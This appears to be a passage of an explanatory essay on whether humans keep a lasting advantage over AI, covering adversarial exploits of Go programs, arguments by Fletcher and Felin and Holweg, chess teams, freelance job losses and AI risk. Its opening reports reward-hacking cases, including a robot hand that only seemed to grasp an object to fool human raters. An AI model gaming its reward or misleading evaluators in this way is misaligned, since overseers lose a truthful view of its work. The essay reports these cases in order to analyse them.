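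- In the war game StarCraft II, programs earned rewards for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The programs let the shields recover and damaged them again, when they could have destroyed the units.
- People watched video clips of a robot hand and judged how well it was grasping an object. The hand learned to sit between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was holding it.
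- A program playing Pokémon got a reward whenever the screen looked new. It stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept changing the picture.

If a person had played the boat race this way, most people would say she had reframed the problem by seeing that only the points mattered. The program had nothing to reframe, because its training rewarded whatever scored well. Its designers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. These programs did the unexpected by following their stated goals more literally than a person would, so unexpected moves don't have to come from people. The results weren't always valuable, though. Watching flowers was useless to the researcher who wanted the program to explore.

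The collection shows that a program can find a move that experts had overlooked or ruled out. It does not show how often programs do this, because it is a selection of surprising stories, many of them told by the people who built the systems.

### When surprise works

KataGo could not change during a game or between games, so a trick that worked once kept working. Libratus, by contrast, was updated each night. Its developers had it calculate better replies to the bet sizes that the professionals had been using, which closed the gaps they were starting to find. Its developers also aimed for a strategy that nobody can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each option at random a third of the time. An opponent can do anything, however original, and will still only break even in the long run. Surprise would be equally useless against perfect play in Go, but KataGo is evidently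 far from perfect. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose each new idea has a 5% chance of beating a machine. Someone with one attempt will probably lose, but someone with 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. If the machine doesn't change, she can then use that idea again and again, as Pelrine did. If its developers repair each flaw as soon as she exploits it, she will lose about 19 times for every win. The adversary that found the ring could play a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo. Anyone with a copy of a system can practise in the same way, but a person who first meets the system in a real contest can't.

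Failure also has to do little harm. Losing a practice game wastes only time, and if the detector had spotted a Marine, he would have lost only the game. The programs in the boat race and the StarCraft battles also had a fixed reward, as many attempts as they needed and no real harm from crashing. In a war, a soldier who somersaulted towards an armed robot would need the trick to work the first time.

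## Does any remaining human edge amount to a lasting advantage?

Some writers think people are strongest in situations like a real military mission, where a soldier can't practise against the enemy's machine and may know very little about what she will find. Others think the human edge lies in science and business, where people form theories before they have evidence for them. If either view is right, people may have an advantage that better AI training won't remove.

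### Planning with little information

Angus Fletcher's argument draws partly on his work with US Army Special Operations, whose soldiers often have to act on little information. He told Ohio State Alumni Magazine that a computer gets smarter with more data, but that "99 percent of the time in life, there isn't enough data". In his account, neurons evolved to cope with this and can start an action without any input, while transistors only process inputs. He argues that this lets people make a sensible plan before they know all the facts and then test it. He says a computer that is short of data has to make some up by random processes, and he blames this for hallucinations, the confident false statements that models sometimes produce.

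Language learning gives his claim some support, because people learn to talk from far less language than AI models do. *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) estimates that a child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. The largest models of early 2024 were trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as many.

But learning a skill is different from using it in a new situation. A special operator who arrives in an unfamiliar village brings years of training and a lifetime of dealing with other people. A trained model has also learned a great deal beforehand, and it can draft a plan from a one-page briefing. To support Fletcher's claim, someone would have to show that the model needs a longer briefing than the soldier to plan equally well. Fletcher reports no such comparison in his interview. He says that the Army would never send AI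 on a mission alone. That caution may be wise, but it doesn't establish how much briefing the model needs.

The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 come closer to measuring the human edge. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's notes. Most of the human lead on these games disappeared in six months.

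But these games have fixed rules, and no enemy is trying to deceive the player. Made-up data is also less useful outside a game. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne discuss driverless cars that learn in simulated streets. If the simulation leaves out something important about real streets, its data will too, and the car may be unprepared for a snowman in the road. Fletcher may therefore be right for now about some dangerous physical work, but his claim that the limit is permanent rests on his argument about logic gates, which fails.

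### Believing something before the evidence arrives

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study business strategy and management, argue that people can think ahead of the data and language models can't. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A language model learns from existing text, so it favours the claims that text makes most often.
2. New knowledge often starts with a belief that the existing evidence doesn't support. They call this a data–belief asymmetry.
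3. People who hold such a belief work out what would make it come true, and run experiments that produce new evidence.
4. A language model has no way of doing this, so it cannot produce new knowledge except by a fluke.

Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that a machine heavy enough to carry a person could not fly. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of the time, also thought it impossible. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. Wilbur Wright still wrote in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

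Wilbur Wright and his brother Orville asked why earlier attempts at flight had failed, and divided the task into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. They built a wind tunnel to test different wings, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift. They flew in December 1903. Felin and Holweg think dividing the task this way was the crucial step, because the brothers then knew which data to collect.

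They also imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so they expect the model to call Galileo deluded.

If someone simply asked that model whether the Earth moves, it might well give the majority view. But a language model predicts what comes next in a particular context, not which opinion is most common overall, so a good model given Galileo's observations and the opening of his argument should continue the argument. Developers can also train a model on whether its answers pass a test, which rewards a correct minority view. GPT-6 Astra settled Erdős's conjecture 74 by disproving what Erdős and his colleagues had suspected.

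The Wright brothers' success doesn't show that an inventor needs to believe against the evidence. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked a case in which the unlikely belief turned out to be true. Samuel Langley also believed in flight, and he failed publicly nine days before the brothers succeeded. They succeeded because of their method, which someone can use without sharing their faith. Suppose an idea has a 1% chance of working, a test costs $1,000 and success would be worth $1 million. The expected return is $10,000, so the test is worth running even for someone who thinks the idea is probably wrong.

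### What a model can find beyond its training data

Felin and Holweg also write that a language model "cannot go beyond the realms covered by the inputs". Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this claim in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with particular properties, and to propose changes to DNA that would make it regulate genes in a particular way. The models produced some of the correct answers exactly, even though those answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

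The researchers explain this with the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of items. If the data has ten items, with one fact appearing four times, another three times, and three others once each, the monofact rate is 3/10. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next item will be a fact that has not appeared yet. A high rate suggests that many facts are still missing from the data, and a model trained on such data gives more probability to statements it has never encountered. In the experiments, models trained on data with higher monofact rates made more discoveries.

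They should also make more mistakes, because false statements are missing from the data too. If γ is the average chance that one of the model's plausible new statements is true, the expected ratio is:

discoveries / plausible falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.2, the model produces one discovery for every four falsehoods. Someone then has to test all five, which may be quick for computer programs but take months for new materials. So the experiments are good evidence that models can go beyond their data, but they don't remove the need to test what the models produce. The researchers also chose what the models should look for, which the Wright brothers had to work out for themselves.

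Models can still overstate how much of a new idea has been studied before. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gives an example in which someone asked GPT-6 Sol whether researchers had studied a particular question about predicting what personal information people will share. It answered "Yes—substantially". Given the same evidence and asked for a separate judgement, the same model answered no and estimated a 30% chance that an earlier study existed. A scientist who relied on the first answer might drop a good project. But the model could give a better answer when asked differently, so the problem may be in how it writes ordinary replies rather than in what it can work out.

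Felin and Holweg say they are comparing people with past and current AI, and that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe. Their argument was reasonable as a claim about how the models of early 2024 performed, but it doesn't establish a lasting human advantage.

### An experiment that could decide

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data, to see whether it produces the right questions. Researchers could also run this test with old discoveries, because some have trained models only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest of these models, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Telling an ordinary model to answer as if the year were 1899 doesn't work reliably,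 because later knowledge still affects its answers.

Even models trained only on old text need to be checked for leaks, since a modern preface or a misdated book can reveal the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, it has probably been trained on later text. Failure to answer them is evidence against a leak only if the model can answer similar questions about earlier events.

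Researchers could then give a model trained on text from before 1899 the Wright brothers' task and a simulated wind tunnel. If it identified the three problems, chose useful tests and designed a wing that flew, Felin and Holweg would be wrong about what such models can do. A failure would be harder to interpret. Talkie's training text is only 2% as large as the 13 trillion tokens in their estimate, so a model like it might fail because it had learned too little in general.

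Everyone today knows about aeroplanes, so a comparison with people needs an invented problem. Referees could write a fictional emergency with hidden rules and have experienced planners and current AI agents respond to it. Half of each group would get a two-page briefing and the other half a fifty-page one, and all would be allowed the same number of test actions. In some versions, most of the evidence in the briefing would point to the wrong answer. If Fletcher is right, the human lead will be larger with the short briefing. If Felin and Holweg are right, people will choose more informative tests and do especially well when the evidence is misleading. If the agents did as well as people in every version, both claims would fail for those agents. If people did better, the referees could repeat the test with new problems on each new generation of models to see whether the lead was shrinking.

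### How Frey and Osborne's forecast changed

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford made the best-known forecast of what machines would be unable to do. They estimated that 47% of US jobs were exposed to automation. They named creative intelligence as one of the main barriers to it, along with social intelligence and handling objects in messy surroundings. They put journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects at low risk.

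Frey and Osborne revised their view after ChatGPT appeared. In a paper written in 2023 and published in 2024, they accept that AI can now automate creative tasks that mostly recombine existing ideas. They expect it to be better at sequels than at new kinds of work. They think it might write another Batman plot, though a dull one without human help, but not Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*. In Boden's terms, they no longer consider combinational creativity a barrier to automation, but they still consider something like transformational creativity to be one.

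One of their reasons is that nobody knows how to ask for a breakthrough. Marcel Duchamp submitted a porcelain urinal to an art exhibition in 1917, and they ask what prompt could have produced that idea. Frey told Fortune (2023) that "Shakespeare already existed", but someone who wants something entirely new has no example to point to. A program improves by raising a score, and it is hard to define one for art that doesn't exist yet.

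The successes in mathematics since then fit this reasoning, because a proof checker gives models an exact target. In the same reappraisal, Frey and Osborne also thought that language models might already be near their limit, because developers were running out of text and larger models would cost too much. That view fits less well with the successes, which include proofs of results that experts had failed to prove.

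The 2013 forecast was also a poor guide to the jobs it rated as at risk. Verso Books' *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* says commentators took the forecast as a warning of mass unemployment, which had not happened by 2020. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might be able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Still, ten years later many of the jobs they rated as at risk remained, and some they rated as safe looked vulnerable. That is a good reason to be cautious about any new list of things only people can do.

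### How long chess teams stayed ahead

People might keep an edge as partners of machines even after losing to them, and chess has the longest record of this. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers removed most of the advantage he got from calculating better.

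In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which positions each computer should examine and what to do when the programs disagreed. In a similar event in 2014, teams of people and computers won 53 games, and computers playing alone won 42. Those totals are only weak evidence that the teams were stronger, because they don't show how many games each side played.

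In chess, teams of people and programs stayed ahead of programs alone for roughly a decade after programs had overtaken people playing alone. Early programs were poor at long-term planning, and a person could steer them away from positions they misjudged. The teams lost their lead because programs improved at these things. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned chess by playing against itself and beat the leading program, Stockfish, often giving up pieces for long-term pressure.

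A human partner can become a burden to the computer. Suppose a person overrules the computer ten times in a game, and each good correction helps as much as each bad one harms. She helps the team if she is right seven times, but if she is right only twice, the team would do better to play every move the computer chooses, and she would add nothing. She could still help if she knew which two corrections were right, but people found that harder to tell as the programs improved.

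People also have little to contribute in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws.

Most work is less clearly defined than chess. The rules of business change, and a manager has to decide what the company wants before any program can pursue it. Still, chess gives us reason not to assume that people working with a machine will always beat the machine alone just because they do today.

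### Freelance writing and illustration after 2022

Frey and Osborne expected generative AI to push down creative workers' pay without replacing most of them. They compared it to satellite navigation, which let far more people drive for Uber because they no longer needed to know a city's streets. Existing drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived. Similarly, Frey and Osborne expected AI to help average writers and designers undercut more skilled ones. They didn't think cheaper content would create enough extra demand to make up for this, because people have limited time to read or watch it.

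Freelance websites offer a good test because clients there can quickly switch from hiring a person to using a program. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared how freelancers' work on Upwork changed in occupations more and less exposed to AI after new tools came out. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hits both groups equally, such as a general fall in hiring. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in exposed occupations such as writing got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. After the main image generators came out in 2022, freelancers in design and image editing got 3.7% fewer jobs and earned 9.4% less. Highly rated freelancers were not protected from the decline.

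*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, looks at job advertisements on another large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% compared with advertisements for work it could not. Advertisements for writing fell by about 30%, and those for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% after image generators came out.

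The two studies differ partly because one measures advertisements, which may never lead to a contract, while the other follows freelancers, who may lose one kind of work and find another. Neither study can fully rule out other causes that affected writers more than the comparison group. But both found declines in creative work soon after the tools appeared, when the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

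More recent evidence points the same way. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied an online image marketplace that began accepting AI-generated pictures. Buyers got more choice and better pictures, but the AI images crowded out some people who made pictures without AI. In a University of Cambridge survey published in November 2025, Clementine Collett found that 39% of 258 British novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income. Novelists can't always tell why they earned less, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer.

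None of these studies shows that AI writes or draws better than the people who lost work. A client who needs a passable product description quickly may accept a worse one that costs almost nothing. People can therefore be more creative than a machine and still lose income to it. The experiments on variety showed that the best of many human ideas can be better than the best of many AI ideas, but few clients commission a hundred ideas and pay only for the best one.

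### Being better and being relatively better

Economists distinguish two kinds of advantage. A worker has an absolute advantage at a task if she gets more of it done in an hour than her rival. She has a comparative advantage if she gives up less other work to do it than her rival does. She can therefore have a comparative advantage at a task even if her rival is faster at it.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 20 briefs or check 100 contracts, and a person can write 2 briefs or check 2 contracts. The system is better at both. But each brief it writes costs 5 contracts that it could have checked, while each brief the person writes costs her only 1. A firm with one hour of the system's time and ten hours of people's time can divide the work in two ways:

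| Division of work | Briefs written | Contracts checked |
|---|---|---|
| System writes, people check | 20 | 20 |
| System checks, people write | 20 | 100 |

The people should write the briefs, even though the system writes ten times as fast. This is a sound reason to expect that people could still have useful work alongside machines that are better at everything, but it doesn't show that the work will pay well.

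If the briefs are equally good, nobody has to pay a person more for one than the system would charge. The table shows the most that a person could earn in an hour at two different prices for the system's time:

| Price of an hour of the system's time | Person's limit for checking contracts | Person's limit for writing briefs |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | £4 | £20 |
| £1 | 2p | 10p |

If the system costs £200 an hour, each brief it writes costs £10, so a person who writes two can earn up to £20. If it costs £1 an hour, each brief costs 5p, and she can earn no more than 10p. Writing briefs pays her five times as much as checking contracts in both cases, so her comparative advantage is the same, but she can't live on what she earns in the second.

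The system's time is expensive only while it is scarce, when using it for briefs means leaving valuable contracts unchecked. If developers can run as many copies as customers want, the system can do both tasks, and the price falls towards the cost of electricity and chips. A person can't match that price, because she has to pay for food and rent.

Comparative advantage can also move, so the theory doesn't guarantee that creative work will stay with people. If the next version of the system writes 200 briefs an hour but still checks 100 contracts, it gives up only half a contract check for each brief it writes. People should then check contracts and leave the writing to the machine.

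Other things could protect people's pay for longer, and none of them requires people to be more creative than machines. Some readers prefer work by a person, whatever its quality. Frey and Osborne expect meeting people face to face to become more valuable as AI takes over online communication. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) separates what AI can do from what organisations will let it decide, which also depends on how well they can check its work and who is accountable. A board may want a human executive to answer for a decision even if a program would have made a better one.

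### From "not creative" to "not dangerous"

Some critics take the supposed limits of machines as a reason not to fear them. Landgrebe and Smith titled their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) reports their view that a machine cannot have a will and that nobody can engineer one as intelligent as a crow. Fletcher told Ohio State Alumni Magazine that AI can't take over because it has no desires and cannot plan, since plans are stories. He said that people who don't want AI to do something should just not prompt it.

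This step also depends on the false premise that only something creative or generally intelligent can do great harm. A virus is neither, but it can kill millions of people. AlphaGo beats people at Go, though Landgrebe and Smith deny that it is intelligent. A system as good at breaking into computers as AlphaGo is at Go could be dangerous even if it couldn't write a good novel.

Fletcher's advice works only for someone who controls every prompt, and criminals and hostile governments can prompt a system too. Even a well-meant instruction can have bad results. The program in the boat race circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing because its designers had told it to score, not because it was rebelling.

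Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that human-level AI is impossible, but unlike them he doesn't find this reassuring. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), he writes that recent politics makes him suspect that ruling the world doesn't require general intelligence. He means that machines can come to dominate people's lives through surveillance, propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, not through a robot uprising. Technology leaders who believe that such progress is inevitable help this happen.

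He worries most about what he calls the degeneration effect, in which people lose skills that they leave to machines. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the antenna of its satellite navigation system stopped working properly, and the system began giving wrong positions. The crew trusted it for some thirty hours, an officer failed to report that he had not seen an important buoy, and the ship ran onto a sandbank. The navigation system had no creativity or intelligence, but it caused the accident because the people on board had stopped checking it.

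Fjelland's examples are accidents in which people depended too much on machines, not cases of machines overpowering people. A few examples don't show how common such accidents are, and automation has also prevented many. But they do show that weak machines can still be dangerous, and that people could lose an advantage even if the machines don't improve. If writers and planners hand most of their practice to AI, the next generation may be worse at the skills that were supposed to keep people ahead.
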